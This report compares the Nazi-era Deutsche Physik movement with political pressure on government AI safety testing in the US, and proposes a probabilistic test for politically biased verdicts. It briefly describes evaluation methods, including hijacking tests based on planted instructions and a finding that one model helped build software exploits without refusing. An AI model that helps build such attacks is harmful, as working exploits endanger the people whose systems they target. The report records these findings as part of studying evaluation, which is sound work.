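# Deutsche Physik as a model for political pressure on AI safety evaluation

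## What Deutsche Physik was and what AI safety evaluations are

Deutsche Physik ("German physics"), also known as Aryan Physics, was a movement among German physicists who rejected Albert Einstein's theory of relativity and much of modern theoretical physics as "Jewish". Its leaders, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, had both won the Nobel Prize for experimental work. They taught that race determines how a person does science. When the National Socialists came to power in 1933, Lenard and Stark tried to make race and political loyalty the standard by which Germany appointed physicists, funded research and judged theories. The movement shares its name with a four-volume textbook that Lenard published in the 1930s.

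An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, and whether its safeguards work. Companies test their own models, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to run these tests too. A government can also pressure an institute it owns. Historians have documented in some detail how the Nazi state and its allies pressured physicists and how the physicists responded, which makes the German case a useful guide to what to look for.

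### The course of the movement

According to Einstein's theory of relativity, published in two parts in 1905 and 1915, measured times and lengths depend on the observer's motion, and gravity is a curvature of space and time. Quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in the mid-1920s, is the theory of atoms and light. In it, energy comes in discrete steps, and the equations give probabilities instead of definite paths.

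Some older experimentalists disliked these theories for reasons unrelated to race. Relativity did away with the ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, and many physicists had built their careers on it. They thought other causes might explain the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, or the failure of the Michelson–Morley experiment to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and they distrusted the eclipse measurements that had made Einstein famous. The new physics also required mathematics that many of them could not follow. The science writer Philip Ball, in *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"*, dates Lenard's first criticism of relativity to 1910, before the explicitly racial arguments of the 1920s.

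Ball also emphasizes wounded pride. Lenard had found that the energy of electrons knocked out of a metal by ultraviolet light depends on the light's wavelength, not its intensity. Einstein explained the result in 1905 and later received a Nobel Prize for this, and Lenard felt robbed. Stark became hostile later. In 1907, as a journal editor, he had invited Einstein, then little known, to write a review article on relativity.

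The public campaign began in August 1920, when Paul Weyland, a far-right agitator without real scientific training, held a meeting against relativity in the Berlin Philharmonic. Antisemitic pamphlets and swastika lapel pins circulated in the hall. Weyland claimed to represent a working group of German scientists for the preservation of pure science, but no such group existed. A month later Lenard and Einstein debated relativity at a scientific congress in Bad Nauheim. Neither liked the outcome, and Lenard resigned from the physicists' professional association in protest. In June 1922 nationalist officers murdered Germany's Jewish foreign minister, Walther Rathenau. Einstein feared for his own life and declined to speak at that year's congress in Leipzig. The physicist Max von Laue lectured on relativity in his place, and Stark supplied the audience with pamphlets against the "Jewish theory".

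Stark gave up his chair at Würzburg the same year, put his Nobel money into a porcelain venture that failed, and then applied for other professorships without success. By then he and Lenard had placed their hopes in Hitler's party. In May 1924, six months after Hitler's failed coup in Munich, they published "The Hitler spirit and science", an article praising him. Hitler and his deputy Rudolf Hess visited Lenard at home in 1926.

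Four institutions shaped a German physicist's working life in the 1930s. The Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt (PTR) in Berlin was the national institute for physical standards and measurement, and one of the best-equipped laboratories in the country. The Notgemeinschaft, later called the German Research Foundation (DFG), was the main source of research money. The German Physical Society (DPG), founded in 1845, was the physicists' professional association, which Lenard had left. It held their meetings and awarded the Planck Medal for theoretical physics. The Reich Education Ministry under Bernhard Rust oversaw the universities, had a say in who became a professor, and came to direct the scientific societies as well.

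Stark gained control of two of the four when the new regime made him president of the PTR in 1933 and of the Notgemeinschaft in 1934. Hoffmann and Walker (2004), in *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism*, write that he wanted to become "dictator of physics" and control university appointments, the journals and the DPG. At the PTR he introduced the leadership principle, the Nazi rule that replaced elected committees with one appointed head who decided alone. He did not gain control of the DPG. At its meeting in Würzburg in September 1933, Stark announced that the PTR would become the central executive body for German physics, but von Laue had already spoken against the campaign, using the story of Galileo and the Church, and the society chose an industrial physicist, Karl Mey, as its next president.

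Stark quarrelled with influential National Socialists, lost control of the Notgemeinschaft in 1936, and had to retire from the PTR in 1939. Between those dates, he publicly attacked the quantum physicist Werner Heisenberg, who was about to take the chair of theoretical physics in Munich. In 1939 the chair went to Wilhelm Müller, a mechanical engineer who taught only classical physics. His appointment was probably the movement's last sizeable gain.

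Deutsche Physik lost influence during the war. In 1942 Carl Ramsauer, an industrial physicist who headed the DPG, sent the education minister a memorandum warning that Germany had lost its lead over American physics and was neglecting theory. In 1943 the DPG gave the Planck Medal to two quantum theorists, Pascual Jordan and Friedrich Hund, and the movement's own journal printed an article by Heisenberg on modern theoretical physics. Ball concludes that the authorities eventually ignored Deutsche Physik.

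The expulsion of Jewish scholars was separate from Deutsche Physik. In April 1933 the government purged the universities and state research centres along with the rest of the civil service, and this did not depend on any theory about relativity. Lenard and Stark added a doctrine about the content of physics, under which an author's origin or sympathies counted against a result. By that doctrine a physicist with no Jewish ancestry could still do "Jewish" physics, and Heisenberg was the leading example.

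### How an AI safety evaluation works

Hoffmann and Walker explain the PTR to American readers by comparing it to the US National Bureau of Standards. That bureau became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, and it now houses the unit that tests advanced AI models for the US government. The unit, abbreviated CAISI until autumn 2026, is now CAISSI.

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what such a test involves. It concerns a language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with open weights, meaning anyone can download and run it.

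Evaluators begin by choosing a threat. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises them to decide why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure before they test anything. (The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.) CAISI tested GLM-5.2's general ability, its skill at cyberattack, its willingness to help with dangerous requests, and its resistance to hijacking, in which an outsider plants hostile instructions in an e-mail or document that the model processes. It did not test whether the model tends to deceive its users. No later step can make up for such an omission, because a danger that nobody chose to examine will not turn up in the results.

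Next, evaluators build or borrow a task that stands in for the threat. For cyberattacks, CAISI used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must write the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen markers record how far it gets, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice.

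A poor choice of task can mislead in either direction. If the questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model may score well from memory, so the network suggests keeping questions or answers private. A narrow task may also miss risks that a similar one would reveal. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests in CAISI's set of 30, but it never refused to help build an attack on ten ExploitBench tasks.

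Evaluating some threats requires human subjects. In a human uplift study, researchers give an AI system to some participants but not others and compare how well the two groups carry out a task. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners of the method and found problems at every stage, though the results of such studies increasingly inform decisions about AI. CAISSI's draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

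Running the model involves several decisions, each of which is defensible and affects the score. Evaluators choose the prompt, tools, computing budget and number of attempts. They also try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. If they do too little of this, they underestimate the danger. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and budget. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, and for most of the safeguard tests it used the public versions.

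The score then has to be compared with a threshold. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4 per cent of the markers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 40.7 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent, but those figures do not show when a model becomes too dangerous to release. Some developers set thresholds in safety frameworks, which are company policies that define levels of capability and the protections each level requires. CAISI set no pass mark for GLM-5.2. It compared the Chinese model with American ones and judged its general ability to be about that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released some six months earlier. Deciding when a model is too dangerous to release depends partly on how much risk a society is prepared to bear. Measurement cannot settle that, and an elected government has a fair claim to a say in it.

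Finally, evaluators write a report that interprets their results. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, and included Z.ai's claims alongside its own results. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built itself and considered free of leaked questions.

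In January 2026, CAISI acknowledged in a NIST call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell a slanted choice of task or threshold from a merely debatable one.

### Who evaluates, and what depends on the result

Developers do much of the testing themselves and publish the results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model. Outside nonprofits also test models. METR, one of the best known, studies how well AI agents carry out long tasks unaided and has published a protocol for others to follow. The two government bodies most relevant to this report are CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

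CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 after an executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit must evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. The same page also charges it with defending the interests of the industry whose products it evaluates, by serving as that industry's main contact in the government and guarding American technology against "burdensome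 and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

It does so on little money. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the figure at about $15 million for the year by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and puts the British institute at almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both funding ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

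CAISI cannot require companies to submit models for testing, so it relies on voluntary agreements. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024. Axios reports in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in spring 2026, and had renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. The agreements provide for evaluations before and after a model's release, and for joint research. Transformer points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to act on the findings.

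Developers nonetheless use evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release and what safeguards it needs. Government buyers use them too. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of models for USAi, a federal platform for AI tools. The British institute, which also lacks regulatory powers, works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, Transformer found several weaknesses whose discovery was credited to the British institute and none credited to CAISI.

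Test results had little influence on the largest American decisions of 2026. When the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before. By Transformer's account, its findings counted for little compared with the views of officials and business leaders the president listened to. Disregarding an evaluation is a different failing from falsifying one, because the honest result remains intact. But the episode does show that the testers now work close to the centre of power.

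After 1933, German physicists had their results judged by political standards. Officials favoured some theories over others, loyalists ran the physicists' institutions, and physicists faced dismissal and public denunciation. Many changed what they said before anyone told them to. This report examines which of these ways of distorting scientific judgement also exist in AI safety evaluation. Comparing methods of pressure does not equate any present government with the Nazi regime.

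## When a scientific judgement is political

A judgement on a scientific result is political when it changes with the author's politics, origin or usefulness to those in power while the evidence stays the same. Lenard and Stark applied such a political criterion to physics and published a theory to justify it.

### The doctrine of racially determined science

Lenard (1935) began his textbook's foreword, *Foreword to "German physics"*, by imagining a reader who protests that science is international. He answered that science, like everything else people create, "is determined by race or by blood". To explain why physicists in many other countries did work much like Germany's, Lenard said they could do so only to the extent that their peoples were also mainly Nordic. This made good foreign physics a sign of Nordic ancestry, so no discovery anywhere could count against his theory.

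Stark (1934), in *Respect for Facts and Aptitude for Exact Observation*, claimed that Germans observe things "exactly as they are", while Jews attend to facts only so far as the facts suit their opinions. Heinrich Hertz, who discovered electromagnetic waves and had once been Lenard's mentor, was an awkward case for this claim because he was partly of Jewish descent. Stark suggested that Hertz owed his gifts to his German mother, and he attributed other good work by Jewish scientists to imitation of Germanic models.

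In 1938 Stark presented the doctrine to foreign readers in "The Pragmatic and the Dogmatic Spirit in Physics", an article in the British journal *Nature*. TIME's *Science* (1938) summarized it for American readers. Stark wrote that pragmatic physicists advance from established experimental results to new ones, while dogmatic physicists start from ideas in their own heads or from arbitrary definitions of symbols. He said the dogmatists loudly announce any agreement with experience and doubt any experiment that contradicts them. His main example of dogmatic physics was relativity. He also attacked wave mechanics, a form of quantum theory, for leaving the electron "arbitrarily smeared" around the atom.

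Up to that point, a reader could have answered Stark by looking at the experiments, but he then sorted the two kinds of physicist by race. He wrote that the founders of the subject since Galileo had mostly been "Aryans" and that Jews were numerous among the dogmatists. Since he also found dogmatism in Jewish theology and in Marxism, he concluded that it was a general quality of the Jewish spirit. Even if his count had been accurate, it could not have shown whether any particular theory was true. The editors of *Nature* declined to comment on his views for the moment, but said they would be surprised if scientists generally accepted such limits as the best way to advance knowledge.

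Deutsche Physik judged a theory by its author's ancestry instead of the evidence. A physicist who doubts relativity can test it by measuring Mercury's orbit or the bending of starlight near the Sun, but a believer in the doctrine could reject it because Einstein was Jewish. Bruno Thüring, a Nazi mathematician whom Ball quotes, called relativity "less a scientific than a political problem". Hitler wrote that the question "who is it who wants to know something" comes before all scientific work. Ball warns against reading such remarks as official research policy. Lenard called relativity a "Jewish fraud" but also maintained that Aryans had already discovered everything important in it, so his verdict on the same physics depended on who was credited with it.

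In the introduction to *Deutsche Physik*, Lenard (1936) wrote that the findings of natural science concern things that exist independently of us and our thinking. He also compared the differences between the minds of human races to those between fleas and elephants. If nature is independent of the mind, race could at most affect who discovers a law, not whether the law holds, and anyone of any origin could check it. On that view, Lenard had no racial ground for rejecting relativity.

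### A formal test

The political criterion can be defined with conditional probabilities. Let V be the verdict on a result, such as "accept". Let E be the evidence for it, and A a political attribute. A sound judgement satisfies

P(V | E, A) = P(V | E)

This means that knowing the political attribute does not help anyone who already knows the evidence to predict the verdict. The American sociologist Robert Merton stated a similar rule in 1942. *Normative Structure of Social Science* (Hillmert, 2021) quotes his view that scientists should judge claims by "preestablished impersonal criteria", namely agreement with observation and with what is already confirmed.

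Suppose two physicists, one a party member and one Jewish, send a journal the same measurement of the same spectral line, made with the same apparatus and equally small errors. If the editor accepts half of all papers with evidence this good, each author should have a 50 per cent chance. Now suppose the editor accepts nine in ten such papers from party members and one in ten from Jewish authors. If the two groups submit equally often, the journal still accepts half of these papers overall, so the bias appears only when someone compares the two groups' acceptance rates for papers with equally good evidence.

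Unequal acceptance rates alone don't show that a judgement is political, because one group may have submitted weaker measurements. An incompetent editor can also satisfy the equation, for example by accepting every paper. The attribute A can describe a finding rather than a person, such as whether the finding pleases the minister who pays for the laboratory.

Facts about authors are sometimes relevant, as a defender of Stark could reply. Referees rightly distrust a physicist who has fabricated data, and that record belongs in E because it consists of past observations of the person's reliability. Stark claimed in effect that race belonged there too. To establish this, he would have had to judge many results without regard to race and then check whether Jewish authors had made more errors. Instead he used race to decide which achievements were genuine, as he did with Hertz. And once another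 laboratory has repeated an experiment, even a real statistical difference between groups would add almost nothing to the evidence about its result.

The equation holds trivially if E means the whole paper. Stark identified the "dogmatic spirit" largely by its mathematical style, so he could find it in Heisenberg as well. Anyone who has the whole paper has already seen its style, so the label adds no information. E must therefore mean only the support for the result, that is, the measurements and the reasoning from them. A judge who then treats two equally well-supported theories differently because one is more abstract has to show that abstraction makes a theory more likely to be wrong.

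Max von Laue, Stark's opponent in the DPG, could have judged Lenard's textbook by his own political criterion when he reviewed it. In *Review of Philipp Lenard's "German physics"* (1936), he praised Lenard's deep understanding of many parts of physics and said that the book could not exactly be a modern textbook. He may have been courteous partly out of prudence, but his objection concerned the book's content, and he could have raised it against an author of any politics.

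### Truth, topics, judges and publication

People who complain of "political interference in science" may mean that politics is deciding what is true, what gets studied, who may judge, or what gets published. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* makes a similar division, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, between choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a theory, and spreading and using results. It reports that most philosophers of science find the influence of values contentious only in gathering evidence and accepting theories.

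It is never legitimate to decide what is true by a political criterion. Mercury's orbit does not depend on who governs Germany, so a verdict about the orbit that changes with the government must be wrong under at least one government.

Politicians often have a proper role in deciding what gets studied. A parliament may fund cancer research and leave string theory to other funders. Douglas, a philosopher who rejects the ideal of value-free science, notes that even this ideal allows moral and political values to guide the choice of projects, the limits on experiments on people and the use of results. Stark did serious damage when he cut off money for theoretical physics, but cutting a theory's funding is different from declaring it false.

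Governments also have good reasons to restrict who may judge. They can require qualifications, exclude people with a financial stake, and demand security clearance for secret work. Stark used this kind of reasoning to defend the dismissal of Jewish scientists in an earlier letter to *Nature*, which JTA's *Johannes Stark Flirts with High Nazi Officials* reprinted at length. He wrote that the government did not wish to attack the freedom of research and had merely passed a civil service law covering officials of every kind, from which scientists could claim no exemption. Stark was right that a rule about officials differs from a ruling on physics, but his defence fails because excluding people for their ancestry is unjust even if no scientific verdict changes. His 1934 text also gives a less innocent reason. It rejects the idea that the state should evaluate scientists "strictly on the merits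 of their scientific activity", and demands that "nationally-conscious German men" hold the leading posts. It then adds, as a separate argument, that Jews do science differently, which uses a claim about what is true to defend a rule about who may judge.

Decisions about what to publish also mix scientific and political judgement. A government may reasonably keep instructions for making a pathogen secret, but it must not suppress a finding because it is embarrassing. Selective publication can mislead the public even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators each test a different AI model soundly, and three find a serious danger. If the government releases only the seven reassuring reports, readers will conclude that none of the tested models is dangerous, even though every published report is sound.

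### Three hard cases

Rudolf Tomaschek took his doctorate under Lenard and became his assistant. In the 1920s he repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment and others like it. He again found no sign of the ether, which strengthened the case for relativity, a theory he opposed. From 1933 he edited new editions of a well-known physics textbook, Ernst Grimsehl's *Lehrbuch der Physik*. The book included the Lorentz transformation, the equations that convert one observer's times and distances into those of another observer moving at constant speed, but omitted Einstein's name and his interpretation of the equations.

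Tomaschek's judgement of the equations was sound because he accepted them on the evidence. His omission of Einstein's interpretation is harder to judge. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had explained the equations by the effects of motion through the ether, while Einstein derived them from the nature of space and time, without an ether. Both accounts predict the same measurements, so a physicist could prefer Lorentz's for scientific reasons. But an author with a scientific objection would normally describe the rival account and argue against it. Removing Einstein's name served no scientific purpose. The political criterion had therefore affected what was published, and students learned the correct equations with a false history.

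In 1938 Himmler, the head of the SS, advised Heisenberg to distinguish for his listeners between the results of research and the researcher's "personal and political attitude", which would have suited such a book. Read literally, this is the formal test, but Ball takes it to mean that Heisenberg should stop mentioning Einstein. A rule against judging work by its author can therefore also be used to avoid naming the author.

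Stark's preference for experiment raises a different problem, because it may well have been sincere. Many good physicists share it, and a referee who demands experimental support from everyone satisfies the equation. Hodder Education Magazines' *The Nobel Prize in 1919* dates his turn against relativity and quantum theory to 1913 at the latest and blames antisemitism, while Ball adds that Stark thought Einstein had stolen his ideas about light-driven chemical reactions. His conduct is easier to assess than his motives. He won his Nobel Prize partly for the Stark effect, the splitting of spectral lines in an electric field. Physicists needed quantum theory to explain the effect, but he never fully accepted the theory. Someone who consistently put experiment first would have counted that explanation in the theory's favour.

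Sincerity is a poor guide to whether a criterion is political. Lenard (1933) may have believed everything he wrote in *A Big Day for Science* when the government put Stark in charge of the PTR, celebrating the end of "Einsteinian thinking" and a return to thought "guided only by nature".

An AI safety evaluation has to begin with a choice of which harms to test for. CAISI chose not to test GLM-5.2 for deception. An elected government may make that kind of choice, even for political reasons, as long as the evaluators report what they left out. But if the interpretation of the results depended on who built the model, the judgement of what is true would be political. If a Chinese and an American model each refuse 24 of the same 30 malicious requests and help equally with the other six, an evaluator who calls the Chinese model unsafe and the American one acceptable on that evidence has applied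 a political criterion. The country of origin may still matter to another question, such as which government could obtain users' data, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### If every evaluation contains value choices

Some philosophers deny that scientists can keep values out of their conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the best-known argument to Richard Rudner, writing in 1953. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much risk of error to tolerate, which depends on how bad the error would be. Approving a harmful drug can kill patients, and so can rejecting a good one. An evaluator who declares an AI model safe faces the same trade-off. Calling a technology "dangerous" adds to the difficulty, because it both describes the technology and judges the risk.

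Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report how probable they are and leave the decision to others. An AI evaluator could likewise publish a score and let officials decide whether the model is too dangerous. But Douglas found that values enter earlier in the process. In her case study of experiments on rats exposed to dioxin, experts disagreed over which tissue samples were cancerous, and they also had to estimate the effect of low doses from high ones. A cautious choice in either case guarded against underestimating the risk to the public. AI evaluators make a comparable choice when a model declines a request but gives a useful hint, and they must decide whether that counts as a refusal.

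So the objection is correct, and a workable test has to allow for it. Let S be the standard: the harms that count, the threshold, and the rules for unclear cases. The condition then becomes

P(V | E, S, A) = P(V | E, S)

Values may shape the standard S, but once evaluators have fixed S, the political attribute must make no further difference to the verdict. Two governments with different tolerance for risk can set different standards and reach opposite verdicts on the same score, and both verdicts can be sound. When an official dictates the verdict first, the evaluators must find a standard or a reading of the data that supports it.

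A dishonest official can still rig S itself, for instance by setting the threshold just above a favoured company's usual score. Evaluators make this harder if they publish the standard before testing and apply it to every model, but anyone who can guess the scores in advance can still do it. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt, whose account the encyclopedia also reports, would ask whether someone broke the research community's own conventions in order to reach a particular result. That works well in drug trials, where the conventions are old and detailed, but conventions in AI evaluation are still forming, so an evaluator can distort a test considerably without breaking any.

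## Official approval of theories, tests and vocabulary

Politicians can influence an evaluation without rigging it by deciding beforehand which theories, tests or terms are acceptable, regardless of the evidence for them. Such official approval is easiest to notice when it is a ban, but its clearest instance in German physics was a list of statements that mostly favoured modern theory.

### The Munich list of 1940

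On 15 November 1940, supporters and opponents of Deutsche Physik met in Munich to argue about relativity and quantum mechanics. Wolfgang Finkelnburg, a 35-year-old spectroscopist, organized the meeting. That summer he had become acting head of the Nazi lecturers' league at the technical university in Darmstadt. The league's district leaders had a decisive say in who could qualify as a university lecturer, and Finkelnburg had joined hoping to moderate the league. The meeting became known as the Munich "religious disputation", like the Reformation debates between Catholics and Protestants.

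Finkelnburg invited the physicists Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Otto Scherzer, Georg Joos and Hans Kopfermann and the astronomer Otto Heckmann to speak for modern theory. For the other side, Alfons Bühl, once Lenard's assistant, brought Wilhelm Müller, who now held the Munich chair, Rudolf Tomaschek, Ludwig Wesch, Harald Volkmann and Bruno Thüring. Thüring had powerful backing, and from 1940 he ran Vienna's University Observatory (Kerschbaum, Lackner and Posch, 2005, *Critical remarks on Bruno Thüring's polemic against Einstein*). One of the two observers, Herbert Stuart, was an active party member who wanted to tie the DPG more closely to the Nazi state. Hoffmann and Walker note that he and his allies did not follow Aryan Physics, so loyalty to the party did not commit a physicist to Lenard's doctrine.

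The two sides agreed on five written points. They accepted that theoretical physics, with all its mathematical tools, is a necessary part of physics. This was a large concession for Müller and his friends, who had treated mathematical abstraction as a symptom of the Jewish spirit.

They also accepted the experimental facts summed up in special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, as established physics, so Lenard's supporters could no longer call the whole theory a fraud. In return, the theorists agreed that its application to cosmic conditions still needed testing. Nobody in Munich asked for the same caution about classical mechanics, though it would have been reasonable for any theory. None of the five points endorsed general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

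The theorists conceded more in the statement on space and time. It allowed physicists to describe events in four dimensions, three of space and one of time, as a useful mathematical device, but denied that this introduced a new conception of space and time. For Einstein it did, since two events that are simultaneous for one observer need not be simultaneous for another, and no observer's clock is more correct than any other's. A lecturer following the Munich wording could calculate with the theory but had to reject its best-known interpretation, much as Tomaschek had done in his textbook.

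Both sides rejected any connection between relativity and a general relativism, the view that truth or morality depends on one's standpoint. Relativity doesn't imply relativism, so the theorists conceded nothing scientific. But the sentence rejecting the connection answered a political accusation and was unnecessary in a list of findings in physics.

Finally, they recognized quantum mechanics as the only known way to calculate what atoms do, and called for a deeper understanding of the atomic processes behind the formulas. Supporters of Deutsche Physik could read that call as an assurance that the theory was provisional. Einstein hoped for a similar understanding, though nobody could have cited him as an authority.

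A competent physicist could have defended most of the list, and the list helped because it was a political defeat for Deutsche Physik. When Carl Ramsauer took over the DPG, he made Finkelnburg his deputy. Hoffmann and Walker quote Ramsauer's reasons, which were that Finkelnburg had "personally intervened in a very laudable way for theoretical physics" and that a moderate party member would be useful in handling "the more extreme colleagues".

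The evidence for special relativity was nevertheless the same on 16 November as it had been on 14 November, although physicists could now teach the theory more safely. In the terms of the formal test, the verdict had changed without any new evidence. Scientific societies often publish statements of consensus too, but their members can disagree openly, and anyone with relevant knowledge can join the argument. In Munich, an official of the lecturers' league presided, Jewish physicists had no part, and the participants knew the movement could make trouble for its opponents. By bringing the dispute to such a body, the theorists treated its approval as worth having, and they would have had little ground for complaint if it had decided against them.

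The list had no legal force, and no ministry attached a penalty to it. Ball describes the reception of Deutsche Physik in official circles as "decidedly mixed", so there was no settled state doctrine to enforce. The list was useful as protection, but people who wanted that protection had to keep asking for it in language the regime would accept. Hoffmann and Walker reproduce a letter in which the aeronautical researcher Ludwig Prandtl defended modern theory to Himmler. Prandtl called Einstein a first-class physicist but "insufferable as a person", and welcomed the disappearance of inferior work by "non-Aryan" researchers. In his 1942 memorandum, Ramsauer complained that "the justified struggle against the Jew Einstein" had spread to all of theoretical physics. Both men defended good physics while conceding that the persecution of Einstein was justified or at least understandable.

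### Removing words from American frameworks

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science programme describes the plan as an agenda of nearly a hundred federal actions. One of its recommendations is that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change. The framework is a voluntary guide from January 2023 that many organizations use to identify and reduce the dangers of their AI systems.

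The instruction applies to NIST, which cannot easily refuse because it is part of the Commerce Department. The plan set no deadline for the revision. The framework is voluntary, so companies face no sanction for not following it. But it can still have wide effects, since companies borrow its list of risks when they decide what to test.

A few months earlier, the government had changed the terms for outside researchers. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in March 2025 that NIST had sent a new cooperative research agreement to members of the consortium that worked with the US AI Safety Institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills that members should contribute, and instead asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness. It had also dropped work on tools for labelling synthetic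 content and tracing where content came from, and assigned one working group to build tests that would strengthen America's position in AI. A researcher who would not accept the terms could lose a place in the consortium. That would be a real loss for someone who wants to help write federal tests, though a far smaller one than losing a job.

Both changes mainly concern what gets studied, which an elected government may decide. The government goes further if it treats the omission as a finding. Suppose NIST deletes misinformation from the framework and a company then reports that its model presents none of the risks NIST recognizes. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't spread falsehoods. The plan justified the deletion on free speech grounds and offered no evidence that misinformation produced by AI is harmless.

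Defenders of the plan argue, with good reason, that the document Trump is accused of politicizing was already political. The 2023 framework advises organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. The advice had a practical reason, since a varied team may notice harms that a uniform one would miss, but many Americans see those words as one party's programme. "Misinformation" is also a contested label. Officials have sometimes applied it to claims that later proved plausible, and a company that treats misinformation as a safety risk may suppress lawful opinions as a precaution.

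The administration makes a similar complaint about the states. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and JD Supra's summary lists "mandates for ideological bias in AI models" among the concerns behind it. Its targets included a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the administration thought might push developers towards false outputs. If a law did require a model to misstate facts so that groups came out equal, it would fail the formal test, as would a rule favouring the president's party.

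This defence justifies reviewing the framework, but it does not show that banning words is a good way to do it. NIST could test whether diverse teams find more faults in AI systems by having diverse and less diverse teams examine the same model and counting the faults each found. It could define misinformation narrowly, as false factual statements rather than opinions. The plan's instruction applies regardless of either step, so NIST would have to remove the advice on diverse teams even if the experiment showed that it worked.

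### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14434, which changed the federal government's name for artificial intelligence. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), explains that federal departments and agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. NIST announced that it was updating its communications, and its testing unit became CAISSI.

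The new name applies to the same things as the old one. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order adopts the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A program that recommends films meets that definition, so it is now called Super Intelligence in federal documents.

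Researchers and AI companies typically use "superintelligence", written as one word, in a different sense, for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Whether an AI system has reached that level, or is close to it, is among the most important questions a safety evaluator could try to answer. An American official who wants to report that a model has not reached that level must now write that this Super Intelligence is not superintelligent. The evaluator can still measure the same things and publish the same scores, but readers will find the conclusion harder to understand.

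The administration defends the new name as more accurate. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the replacement under the heading of a new era. Giella quotes the order's rationale that today's leading systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. Trump said in December that SI was "a much more accurate term". The name may fairly describe a model that proves new theorems, but it describes the film recommender poorly, and the administration applied it to both without testing their abilities.

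A government is normally free to choose its own vocabulary, and departments have style guides. "Artificial intelligence" was itself partly a promotional term when researchers coined it in the 1950s. The order concerns what agencies publish and, on its face, does not restrict their findings. It binds only the executive branch. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", but that remark created no legal penalty. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by ordering state agencies to keep the old term, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would not adopt the new one.

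By early December 2026 federal officials were mostly complying, but Giella still found both terms on the State Department's page about Pax Silica, a programme to secure the AI supply chain. The Energy Department had announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names. These lapses are harmless, but Wiley warns that federal wording may diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. An evaluator comparing a CAISSI report with a British one would first have to check whether both covered the same class of systems.

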